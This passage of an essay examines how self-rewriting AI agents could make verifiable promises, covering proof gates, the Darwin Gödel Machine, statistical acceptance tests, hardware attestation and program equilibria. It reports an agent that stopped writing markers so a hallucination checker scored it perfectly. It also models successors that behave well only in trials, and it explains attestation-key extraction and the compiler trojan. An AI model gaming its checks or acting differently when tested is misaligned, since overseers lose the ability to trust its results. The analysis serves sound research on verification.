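A counterpart dealing with such a promiser gets a proof that repayment is assertible many layers deep, and must itself infer from this that repayment will happen. Another of Weaver's theorems supports that inference for arithmetical statements. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement to be assertible, with any finite number of layers. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. If the underlying system is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, Weaver's system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

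He also mentions the simpler option of letting the new agent think but not act. In a machine that rewrites itself, this means putting some of the code off limits, much like freezing the repayment program.

### Replacing the proof checker

In one respect, software has already done what the Löbian obstacle seems to rule out. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his 2009 doctorate, replaces its own proof checker while it runs. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, by Myreen and Davis, describes how it works.

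Milawa starts with about 2,000 lines of trusted code, including a checker that accepts only the most basic steps of reasoning. Proofs made of such small steps get very long, so Milawa lets a user submit a new checker that accepts larger steps, together with a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the original checker could have proved. If the current checker accepts this proof, Milawa switches to the new checker.

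The project's page, *Milawa*, calls the first checker A and its successors B, C, D and so on. People can check A by reading it. A checks the proof about B, B checks the proof about C, and so on up the series. The last in the series is a full theorem prover that finds proofs by itself, and Davis used it to find the proofs about B, C and the others.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it applies to claims of the form "if S is provable, then S", which Milawa never has to prove. The claim about B is "if B accepts S, then a proof of S exists that A would accept". This compares what two checkers accept and doesn't say that S is true. It is trivial when B is a copy of A. A user who trusts A can trust B as well, but the trust in A comes from the user. Moore explains in *Milawa* that nobody has to produce A's proof of S. The proof only has to exist, even if it would be too long to write down.

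#### A better gate for the loan

The promiser can use the same idea. Instead of requiring a proof that P and all later programs keep the promise, the gate can require a proof of three facts about P alone:

- P preserves the loan's invariant for as long as it runs.
- P hands over control only through an exact copy of this gate.
- P does not hand over on the due date before it has paid.

T can prove all three properties by examining P's code, because none of them says that later programs behave well. The counterpart accepts that T is consistent, so it can infer that later programs will behave well. The first program preserves the invariant and hands over only to a program with the three properties, which does the same, so whichever program is running on the due date pays. Without the third property, each program could leave the payment to its successor, as in the button example.

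With this change, the promiser can rewrite itself any number of times without using up a stack, but the gate, in effect a small frozen module, stays the same. T still can't prove that the promise will be kept through every rewrite, but the counterpart, which is the party that needs to know, can work it out.

To replace the gate as well, the promiser would have to prove, as in Milawa, that the new gate accepts a program only if some proof would get that program past the old gate. The counterpart then has to trust more than T's consistency. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, T proves that every statement has a proof. A gate that let every program through would then pass the test, because T would prove, falsely, that the old gate could have accepted each of them. So the counterpart should ask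 for a system that it believes to be sound, or insist that the gate stay fixed.

Myreen and Davis settled this question for Milawa using a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its trusted code follows the logic, and that the machine code beneath it runs the trusted code correctly. They found mistakes in the implementation, but none that would have let Milawa prove something false. The soundness proof was possible because HOL4's logic is considerably stronger than Milawa's. Someone who doubts HOL4 would need a still stronger system to check it, which again leads to a stack of systems, each stronger than the one it checks.

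*Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a more recent counterpart to this work for the Lean prover. It is a Lean proof checker written in Lean itself, so people can state and prove facts about the checker within Lean. It runs 20 to 50 percent slower than Lean's original checker and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Gödel's theorem still applies, so a complete proof that Lean is sound would need assumptions beyond Lean's own.

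### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself based on proofs, though no one has fully implemented it. It runs an initial program while searching for a proof that a particular rewrite would yield more reward than continuing the search. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may change any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

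Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle affects this design too. To approve a successor because of the proofs that the successor will later check, the machine has to trust the successor's proof system, and it can't do that if the system is the same as its own. It could limit itself to successors with weaker proof systems, but then the proof system would get weaker with each rewrite.

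Their other objection concerns the alternative to rewriting now, which is to remain a Gödel machine and keep searching. The machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it can't rule out that a contradiction will one day let it "prove" that some action is worth taking, whether or not it is. By luck, that action could be the best one possible. The machine therefore can't prove that rewriting itself now is strictly better than waiting.

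A Gödel machine leaves its code alone when it can't find a proof, so these objections suggest it would more likely pass up many good changes than make harmful ones. It may still accept some good changes. If the new code provably does the same as the old code and only runs faster, the machine can compare the two without relying on either one's future proofs, as Milawa does with its checkers. For a lender, a borrower that rejects too many rewrites is a minor problem compared with one that accepts a harmful rewrite.

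### Agents that estimate instead of proving

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. Demski built on this in 2025 with a theorem about an updateless agent that chooses its response to each observation separately, instead of choosing a whole policy at once. This is closer to the situation of a real agent, which can't work out every later decision in advance and has to trust a later self whose exact choices it doesn't know.

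The theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing an action on its later self is worth no more than letting that self choose, provided the agent expects it to choose at least as well.

That last condition is the hardest to meet, because the agent has to know how good its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also allows only modifications that change the response to a single observation. Demski presents the results as sketches.

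*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up posted online, replaces this perfect knowledge with estimates that improve as the agent learns. Under its assumptions, any apparent advantage of self-modification shrinks to zero on average over a long series of decisions. This result offers little assurance in the loan example, where only one decision matters, because a default on the due date could have almost no effect on a long-run average.

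These results give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change its code, but the counterpart wants to know that the promiser will repay even if it has a reason to change its code.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that admits rewrites on statistical evidence, within a fixed allowance for error, rather than requiring proofs about the successor. The underlying model stays frozen.

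## What tests can show when no proof can be had

The loan program has eleven lines, and a person can say what each one does. A present-day AI system's behavior comes mostly from its weights, and nobody can point to the ones that mean "repay". Proving that the system repays on every run would require showing that no sequence of inputs leads to any other result, and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model.

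The promise can be as much of an obstacle to proof as the program. A promise to "deal fairly" lacks the exactness of "Transfer 6 by the end of day DUE". A borrower might pay on the last evening although it could have paid a month earlier and knew that the lender needed the money. People would disagree about whether that was fair, and a specification has to settle every such case before anyone can start on a proof.

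Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave up on proofs in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) because the effects of a rewrite are so hard to foresee. For example, whether an extra tool helps a coding agent depends on how its language model was trained, and a testing tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another.

Even with an exact specification, a gate could misjudge some successors. A successor could run the gate on its own code, then keep the money if the gate accepts it and repay if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves more generally that if rewrites can depend on the gate, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept all the good ones and none of the bad ones. The only way around this is to limit the problem, for example by judging a bounded amount of behaviour.

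Testing the new version on a sample of tasks and counting its failures shows a counterpart roughly how often it fails on similar tasks.

### Keeping the rewrites that score well

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with test scores. It starts from one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a Python program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round works like this:

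1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it may go on to a larger set.
4. Every version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

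Poor versions stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to good ones. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance. Keeping poor versions makes sense in a search, but a lender would not want a borrower to run a worse version during a loan to get a better one later.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, where agents make requested changes to existing software. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent scored higher, 38.0 percent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, whereas the starting agent did about equally well on those 50 and on the full set. Part of the difference is probably luck, since the best of many agents tends to be one that happened to suit the tasks used to select it. But much of the improvement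 was real, since the evolved agent also did better with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks while the original agent solved 19.0 percent.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later systems that scored 56.7 and 78.3 percent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. They use different language models, so the scores don't show how much the rewriting contributed. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the related systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that makes their modifications.

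#### A perfect score that meant nothing

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to try to fix a fault in the language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers added markers to the record of every real tool call. A model that imitated such a record would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking function would find them. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score at most 2.

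One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had tried methods such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two rewrites, but it had stopped writing the markers, against its instructions, so the checker found no copied markers even though the model could still invent tool calls. The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

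The search rewarded high scores, and removing the markers was a quick way to get one, though nobody had asked for an agent that fools the checker. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns of the same risk and adds that an agent may delete safety restrictions from its own code. The paper's safeguards are all in parts the agent can't modify, and it recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

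### Error budgets and acceptance suites

A system that keeps rewriting itself has many chances to accept a bad rewrite. If each useless rewrite has a 5 percent chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of 40 passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by setting one error budget for the system's whole life. With a budget of 5 percent, the *k*th test may use 5/(*k*(*k* + 1)) percent, which gives 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.42 percent for the third. These shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests are run, so the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that fails to raise the average score is at most 5 percent.

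One experiment applied the method to a program that chooses settings for a numerical calculation, using 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each. When a quick screening on eight sampled tasks was the only test, 76.5 percent of runs accepted at least one setting that was no improvement. No run did so when proposals that passed the screening also had to pass a longer test on fresh samples, which took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. At a stricter accuracy requirement, even the quick screening made no errors. Testing each proposal at the 5 percent level without an overall error budget also produced no errors, so the benefit in this experiment came from the fresh samples, not the budget.

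The budget also makes the system slower to accept real improvements. In one calculation, a small improvement had a 28.7 percent chance of passing a test at the 5 percent level, but only a 4.6 percent chance if it was the tenth change tested under the budget.

The guarantee holds only if the system fixes the candidate before drawing the test samples, the samples come from the distribution the guarantee covers, and no rewrite changes the evaluator or the budget record. Even then, it applies only to the average score. Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit catastrophic losses.

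*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check on tasks the agent could already do. Suppose an agent fails 20 percent of its tasks, and a rewrite may change its scores on the other tasks by up to 0.05 on average. The rewrite could then lower the overall score by up to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so its gains on failed tasks must raise that score by more than 0.04 plus an allowance for sampling error. The added check still wouldn't protect a lender. If repaying a debt is one task in a thousand, a rewrite that makes the agent stop repaying lowers the average score by at most 0.001 and can easily pass both checks.

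An agent's rewrites may also change the tasks it meets and the data used to judge it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* corrects its gate for this but leaves open whether the guarantee still holds. The researchers left that gate out of their trials on real software tasks because it took too long to run.

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a fixed acceptance suite prevents the system from choosing tests that suit its latest rewrite. The tests for each new ability exist before the ability does, and the whole suite, 122 tests in the final version, runs again after every change. The results come from the project's own suite, and the paper calls this a fundamental limitation.

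### How many clean trials are enough

If a successor fails in a fraction *f* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent, and for higher failure rates it is smaller. Statisticians therefore say that 300 trials without a failure put the rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

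The loan needs far fewer trials, because lending pays as long as the chance of default is below one third. A successor that defaults a third of the time repays in all eight trials with probability (2/3)^8, or 3.9 percent. Seven trials would not be enough, since (2/3)^7 is 5.9 percent.

These figures apply to one successor chosen before the trials. Suppose the promiser privately tries 100 successors that each default a third of the time. The chance that at least one passes all eight trials is about 98 percent, and the promiser can present that one. If the counterpart knew there had been at most 100, it could ask for 19 clean trials, which would bring the chance of being fooled back below 5 percent. But a promiser that can produce successors without limit can eventually find one that passes any fixed number of trials. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes the general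 point that a good test result is not enough unless the range of candidates stays limited relative to the data. The easiest remedy is for the counterpart to run its own trials after the promiser has settled on a successor.

### When the promiser gains by behaving differently

Even a fresh set of trials can predict what the successor will do with the real loan only if it treats that loan like another trial. But the promiser gains 6 by defaulting on the real loan and nothing by defaulting in a trial. A successor that repays in trials but keeps the money when the loan is real will pass any number of trials.

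Suppose the counterpart starts with these beliefs about the successor:

| Kind of successor | Probability before trials | After a long clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Always repays | 50% | 55.6% |
| Repays only in trials | 40% | 44.4% |
| Careless, defaults half the time | 10% | Almost 0 |

Before the trials, the chance that the real loan is repaid is 50 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 55 percent. A long clean run practically rules out the careless successor but doesn't help to tell the other two apart, because both pass every trial. The chance of repayment therefore never rises above 55.6 percent, short of the two thirds that the counterpart needs.

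The counterpart could try to make its trials look exactly like the real loan, but the promiser could give its successor a password by which to recognise when the money is real, so the promiser in effect decides how much the counterpart can learn from the trials.

Statistical certificates have the same weakness. When the mix of tasks changes over time, Cai and colleagues reduce their guarantee by the total variation distance between the old mix and the new. This distance is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two mixes. If the successor can always tell a trial from a real loan, the distance between trials and real loans is 1. Scores also run from 0 to 1, so subtracting 1 leaves no guarantee.

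A similar problem arises when an attacker chooses the cases. *Falsifiable Release Gates* reports that its system blocked all 432 attacks in one test. If these were a random sample of future attacks, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.7 percent would succeed. But attackers look for an attack that works and then reuse it, so the 432 can't be treated as a random sample of what they will try.

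### Handing the decision to a small program

A learned promiser doesn't have to prove anything about its weights if the weights don't make the decision. It can write the eleven-line loan program and give that program sole control of the account. The proof that the program repays the loan holds even if nobody can fully analyse the system that wrote the program.

The system in *Falsifiable Release Gates* has a similar design. A language model drafts actions, and a small control program approves or rejects each one. For each approved action, the program issues a single-use token, and the parts of the system that act on the world do nothing without a token. An automatic check went through all 291 states that a simplified model of this mechanism can reach and found no way around the control program. The same check caught three deliberately broken versions, which suggests that it would have detected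 a real gap.

The check shows that no action in the model bypasses the control program, but not that the control program approves only good actions. It did not cover the learned component that scores how risky or unusual an action is.

The system may also propose changes to its own rules. A change that makes them stricter can take effect automatically once it passes the tests, but a change that loosens them needs a person's approval. In the loan, the promiser could be allowed to raise the reserve in line 8 from 6 to 7 but need the counterpart's consent to lower it.

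Handing over the account commits the agent to the payment and little else. The weights still determine how carefully the agent runs the project and what it tells the counterpart about its progress. Only the parts of "deal fairly" that somebody can state exactly, such as a price limit or a deadline for replies, can be written into the program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player makes only one move, so a small program can handle the whole decision.

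In the loan example, binding the payment also makes tests of the project more useful. Once customers can pay only into the bound account, the promiser ends with 4 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it no longer gains by running the real project worse than the trial ones. Eight successful trial projects are then good evidence again, if the counterpart picked them and they resemble the real one. The program must also pay the borrowed 4 directly to the project's suppliers. Otherwise the promiser could be certain of 4 by keeping the loan and never running the project.

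## Showing that the proved code is the code that runs

The promiser could show the counterpart eleven proved lines and run different code. Before lending 4, the counterpart needs to know that a machine is running those lines, will keep running them until day DUE, and controls the account.

### Looking inside the machine

The counterpart could attach its own instruments to the promiser's processor, copy the contents of memory, and compare them with the program it has checked. It can't rely on the machine to report its own memory, because a different program could return a copy of the checked one. This inspection is realistic for one simple processor, but much less so for a system spread over thousands of chips. The promiser can make inspection easier by moving the repayment program to a small, separate computer.

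A copy of memory shows only one moment, so the promiser could load the proved program before the inspection and remove it afterward. The counterpart could ask that the machine log every step, then re-run random stretches of the log to check them. If a tenth of the stretches are false, 30 random checks will miss all of them about 4 percent of the time.

Even a perfect log can show that the proved program ran but can't rule out another program running beside it. To prevent this, the counterpart could try to use up the machine's spare capacity by giving it puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. But the counterpart would have to know how fast the machine is, and a promiser with a faster way of solving the puzzles would still have capacity left over.

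Inspection also exposes everything else the promiser has stored. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, a forum post, suggests giving full access only to an automatic verifier, which reveals nothing except whether a claim is true. The verifier's code is public, and both sides audit it. They still have to establish that the verifier is running that code, but it can be small, and they can build it together.

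### Rebuilding the promiser in front of the counterpart

Under Tim Freeman's proposal, which Dai reported in 2009, nobody has to inspect the old machine. Dai had already remarked in *trade or merge?* (2008) that checking a new AI as it is built seems much easier than proving what an existing one runs. The promiser has had years to hide things in its old machine, but both parties can watch a new one being built from the first part onwards.

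For the loan, Freeman's procedure might go like this:

1. The parties agree on the successor's code, and the counterpart checks the proof.
2. They buy 20 identical computers. The counterpart picks one to use and takes the other 19 apart.
3. They load the code together, each watching with its own instruments.
4. The promiser transfers its account, its keys and the project to the new machine, and shuts down.
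5. The counterpart lends.

If the promiser has tampered with only one of the computers, the counterpart has a 5 percent chance of choosing it. If the promiser has tampered with more than one, the counterpart will take at least one of them apart, but it still has to recognise the tampering.

The promiser rebuilds first, so if the counterpart then refuses to lend, the promiser has rebuilt for nothing. This risk is small if the successor returns control when no loan arrives by an agreed date. When both parties have to be rebuilt, each successor's promise can be written to take effect only once the other party has been rebuilt too, so that whoever goes first is not yet bound to anything the other could exploit.

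### Building one machine together

Dai compared AI systems that want to cooperate to companies, which can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to negotiate contracts and enforce them. Companies that merge avoid some of that bargaining and enforcement, but their managers and employees may pursue their own interests. Two AI systems could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and they would only need to check it once.

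He later called the procedure secure joint construction. It is Freeman's procedure with one change, which is that both old agents hand over their resources and shut down. (Merging in this way allows much the same agreements as reading each other's source code.)

Each party might worry that it will hand over everything while the other holds back. The new machine's program can remove this worry with a fallback. If only one party transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates on behalf of both if both have transferred, and otherwise defects on behalf of the one that has. The payoffs for the decision to transfer are then:

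| | Other transfers | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Hold back** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Transferring never earns less than holding back, and it earns more if the other party transfers too. So it doesn't matter who goes first, as long as the machine can detect whether a transfer is complete. Otherwise, a party could hand over 90 percent of its resources and keep the rest to use unexpectedly later.

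Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noted that the process might stop when only two groups remain, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Joint construction needs no third party, but both parties have to be at the site or have instruments there that they trust.

### Remote attestation

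A counterpart on another continent can't watch a machine being built, but it may be able to rely on the processor's manufacturer. Some processors include a trusted execution environment, which encrypts a program's memory so that the rest of the machine can't read it. Intel and AMD both sell server processors with this feature. Remote attestation is the procedure by which such a processor reports what it is running:

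1. When the program starts, the processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the program changes.
2. The counterpart sends a random number, so that the promiser can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The counterpart checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with one computed from its own copy of the program.

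*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, lists a public tool for computing the expected fingerprint. The procedure takes seconds, and the protection usually slows the machine by only a few percent. Attestation complements a proof well because a fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. The proof can also show that the program never overwrites itself, so a fingerprint taken at the start still matches it on day DUE.

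All of this depends on the secret key staying secret, and researchers have extracted such keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a small device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text until the encryption key changes. An attacker who watches the memory traffic with TEE.fail can therefore see when a hidden value repeats and deduce secrets from the repetition. Intel's older consumer design resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Restoring that protection would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

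*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that an attacker using TEE.fail can obtain the complete key that certifies attestations on Intel's TDX system. The same paper presents an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs only software. The attacker exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which lets them run code on the built-in security processor. They then use a second flaw to read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with those keys can sign a false report that the loan program is running.

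Attackers need access to the machine to insert a device, so *TEE Anchor* considers guarded data centres safer. In the loan, however, the promiser probably owns the machine and would gain 6 by forging a report. *TEE.fail* puts the cost of its equipment at under $1,000, so the forgery would be profitable if one unit of the loan is $1,000.

The parties could rent a machine in a data centre that neither controls. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to verify that a protected program is running in a particular data centre. The parties would again depend on a third party, the data centre's operator, but the operator only has to leave the hardware alone, which is less than a court would have to do to enforce the debt.

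### Cryptographic proofs of execution

Cryptography can provide evidence about a run without relying on trusted hardware. The machine that ran the program produces a short proof that this program, given these inputs, produced this output. This proof covers only that run, whereas the loan proof covers every possible run.

The prover records the machine's state after each step as a row in a table. Each row must follow from the one above by the processor's rules. The prover then encodes the table's columns as polynomials, which turns the rules into equations between polynomials. It commits to the encoding with a hash so that the encoding can't be changed later. The verifier tests the equations at a few random points.

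A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the verifier picks from about 2^64 points, a false equation has less than a one in ten trillion chance of passing one test. *Proof of Collusion*, a forum post on cooperation between agents, describes a related technique for checking a long mathematical proof by reading a few random bits of it. It suggests that agents could use such methods to show that they will keep their commitments.

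Checking a proof takes a fraction of a second, but making one takes much longer. For systems that accept any program, a common rough estimate is that proving a run takes 10,000 times as long as the run itself, and some systems are slower. At that rate, one second of computing takes almost three hours to prove. This is practical for the loan program, which needs far less than a second to handle a month of requests, but a minute of computing by a language model would take about a week to prove. Specialised methods are faster. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported proving a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

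These systems can also fail. In 2025 the developers of RISC Zero, a widely used system, added a missing rule whose absence could have let a prover certify false results. The same year, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a common shortcut that replaces the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function, so that the prover can work alone. For one well-known proof method, they showed how to design a program whose false outputs pass the check. A promiser that writes its own successor could design such a program. The attack requires the program to compute the hash function used in the proof, so a counterpart could refuse any repayment program that computes it, which the eleven lines don't need to do.

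A proof of execution also comes too late for the loan. It can show on day DUE that the program ran, but the counterpart has to lend at the start, and a promiser that has switched to another program won't produce a proof. The parties can avoid this problem by restricting the account instead of the machine. A ledger that both trust could refuse any transfer without a proof that the loan program approved it, and could automatically send 6 to the counterpart if no proof has arrived by the deadline.

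That last rule would help with attested hardware too. An attested program can't pay if the promiser unplugs the machine.

### A compiler that changes the program

If the proof covers source code, the counterpart also relies on the compiler that translates it into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how this reliance can be exploited in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then altered it to add both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. After that, he could delete the alterations from the source so that anyone reading it would find nothing, but compiling it with the altered compiler would still produce another altered compiler.

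A promiser could use this trick to make a compiler recognise line 10 of the loan program and substitute a different account. Checking the source, its proof and its fingerprint would not reveal the change. The counterpart can protect itself by asking for a proof about the machine code, as in proof-carrying code, and by comparing fingerprints of the machine code.

If the proof covers only the source, the counterpart can test the compiler with David A. Wheeler's method, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been altered and always produces the same output from the same source, the final result will match it bit for bit. Thompson warned that someone could hide the same kind of alteration at a lower level, even in a processor's built-in instructions, where a proof about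 machine code wouldn't reveal it.

### Money and copies outside the program

The promiser may have kept a second copy of itself, a hidden account, or an assistant with separate instructions. How much this matters depends on the promise. The promise to repay requires one program to make one payment, and a copy elsewhere does no harm if it can't move the money. The bound program can generate the account's only payment key and never release it. The counterpart then has to confirm that no other program can move the money, which is much easier than confirming that the promiser runs no other programs.

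A promise not to do something is harder to verify. Suppose a firm binds its pricing program never to undercut a competitor. The competitor can confirm that the program is running, but the firm can still sell the same goods more cheaply through a subsidiary that the program doesn't control. To verify the promise, the competitor would need to know about every agent that could act for the firm, including agents the firm set up before the rewrite.

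Freeman's rule that the old agent transfers everything and shuts down addresses this, because an agent with nothing left can't act. But the counterpart sees only what the promiser transfers, not what it keeps. The counterpart can use public records or past income to estimate what the promiser should own, and refuse the deal if too much is missing.

### When the check is slightly unreliable

All these methods leave some chance of error. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a small error can eliminate the value of a commitment.

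Suppose the promiser installs either a program that repays or one that keeps the money, and the counterpart's check gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time in either case. A counterpart that is already certain which program was installed has no reason to lend only when the program passes. If it is certain that the program repays, it should treat a failed check as a false alarm and lend anyway. A promiser that expects this installs the program that keeps the money and gets 10. If the counterpart is certain that the program keeps the money, it treats a pass as an error and refuses, and both get 0.

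Of the two patterns, only the second is an equilibrium. Bagwell's theorem is about pure strategies, in which players don't choose at random. If every result of the observation is possible after every choice the first player makes, and the second player always has a single best response, then the pure-strategy outcomes are the same as if the second player had observed nothing. This holds whether the error rate is 1 percent or one in a million.

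Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that such games also have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players do choose at random, with an outcome close to that of perfect observation. In the loan, with 1 percent errors, it looks like this:

- The promiser installs the program that repays 99.5 percent of the time.
- The counterpart always lends after a pass, and lends after a failure about 39 percent of the time.

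After a failure, a false alarm is twice as likely as a program that keeps the money. The chance of repayment is then exactly 2/3, the threshold at which lending breaks even, so the counterpart is willing to choose at random whether to lend. The promiser expects about 3.98 from either program, and the counterpart expects about 1.97. As the error rate shrinks, these payoffs approach 4 and 2. Van Damme and Hurkens also set out a theory of how players choose among equilibria, and it selects this one.

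A lender seems unlikely to toss a weighted coin after a failed check, and it need not do so if it suspects that some promisers can't rewrite themselves at all. If more than about one in 200 can't, a failed check is again a bad sign, and the lender does best to lend only after a pass. Promisers that can rewrite themselves then do so. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that private information of this sort can restore the value of commitment.

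Bagwell's argument depends on false alarms, in which a program that repays fails the check. If a program that repays always passes, a failure proves that the program is bad, and the counterpart can refuse without doubting the result. Installing the program that repays is then worth 4 to the promiser, and installing the bad one is worth 10 times its chance of passing, so the promiser prefers to repay as long as bad programs pass less than 40 percent of the time. Unlike sampled tests and instrument readings, proof checkers and fingerprint comparisons come close to eliminating false alarms, because they give the same verdict on the same text every time.

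This calculation assumes that wrong passes happen at random, but a promiser that has extracted an attestation key passes every time. If one promiser in three can forge reports and the rest repay, the chance of repayment after a pass is only 2/3, and lending is no longer worthwhile. Forging benefits the promiser only if it costs less than the 6 it saves, so hardware that protects a single loan doesn't have to be unbreakable. But an extracted key can be reused for many loans, so a promiser that expects to borrow from ten lenders could spend almost 60 on extracting one and still come out ahead.

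## Promises that depend on the other agent's code

When two agents can check each other's code, both can rewrite themselves so that each one's promise depends on the other's. Agents need such promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the promises can easily contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

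Promises that depend on the other player's move have a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players promise to match the other's move, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises. The flexible lawyers in the divorce example avoid this problem by responding to the other side's commitment instead of its move, and programs can do the same by responding to each other's code.

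### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program to play an ordinary game for it. Each program receives the other's code and outputs a move, or a probability for each move. The players then get the ordinary game's payoffs. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to switch programs.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers share a computer and must each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops to guarantee that every program reaches a decision, whatever the other program is. An agent that rewrites itself submits a program by installing it as its successor.

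### Cooperating with an exact copy

The program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each described is only a few lines long:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

LaVictoire and colleagues use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with the clique of agents identical to itself. It compares texts without running the other program, so two copies can't get stuck waiting for each other. The rules of the game may give a program its own text, as Tennenholtz's do. Otherwise the program can rebuild its text from a template it contains, a trick programmers call a quine.

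If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects and can get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The players can also rewrite themselves in turn, with one agent installing the program first and showing it to the other. The second agent gets 2 by installing the same text and at most 1 otherwise, so it copies the program. If it doesn't, the first agent's program defects, and the first agent gets at least 1, which is what it would have got without any promise.

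Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing its program while the other keeps defecting.

### Which payoffs programs can reach

Tennenholtz's main theorem covers every game with finitely many players and moves. A set of payoffs is reachable in a program equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Some choice of moves or probabilities, one for each player, produces those payoffs.
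- Each player gets at least its security level.

The proof extends the exact-copy program. The players agree on what each should do, and all submit the same text, which contains the whole agreement. If every text matches, each program plays its owner's part. If one player submits something different, the other programs choose the actions that put the lowest possible cap on that player's payoff. In a two-player game where players may randomise, this cap equals the player's security level, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. A player who leaves the agreement therefore gets no more than its security level, and the agreement already gives it at least that much.

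An equilibrium also cannot give a player less than its security level, because that player could switch to a program that ignores the other player's code and plays the safest strategy.

Economists call results of this kind folk theorems because the original one, about indefinitely repeated games, was widely known before anyone published it. Players in a repeated game punish a defection in later rounds, while players in a program game can punish it in the game's single round, because the defector's program reveals it before anyone moves.

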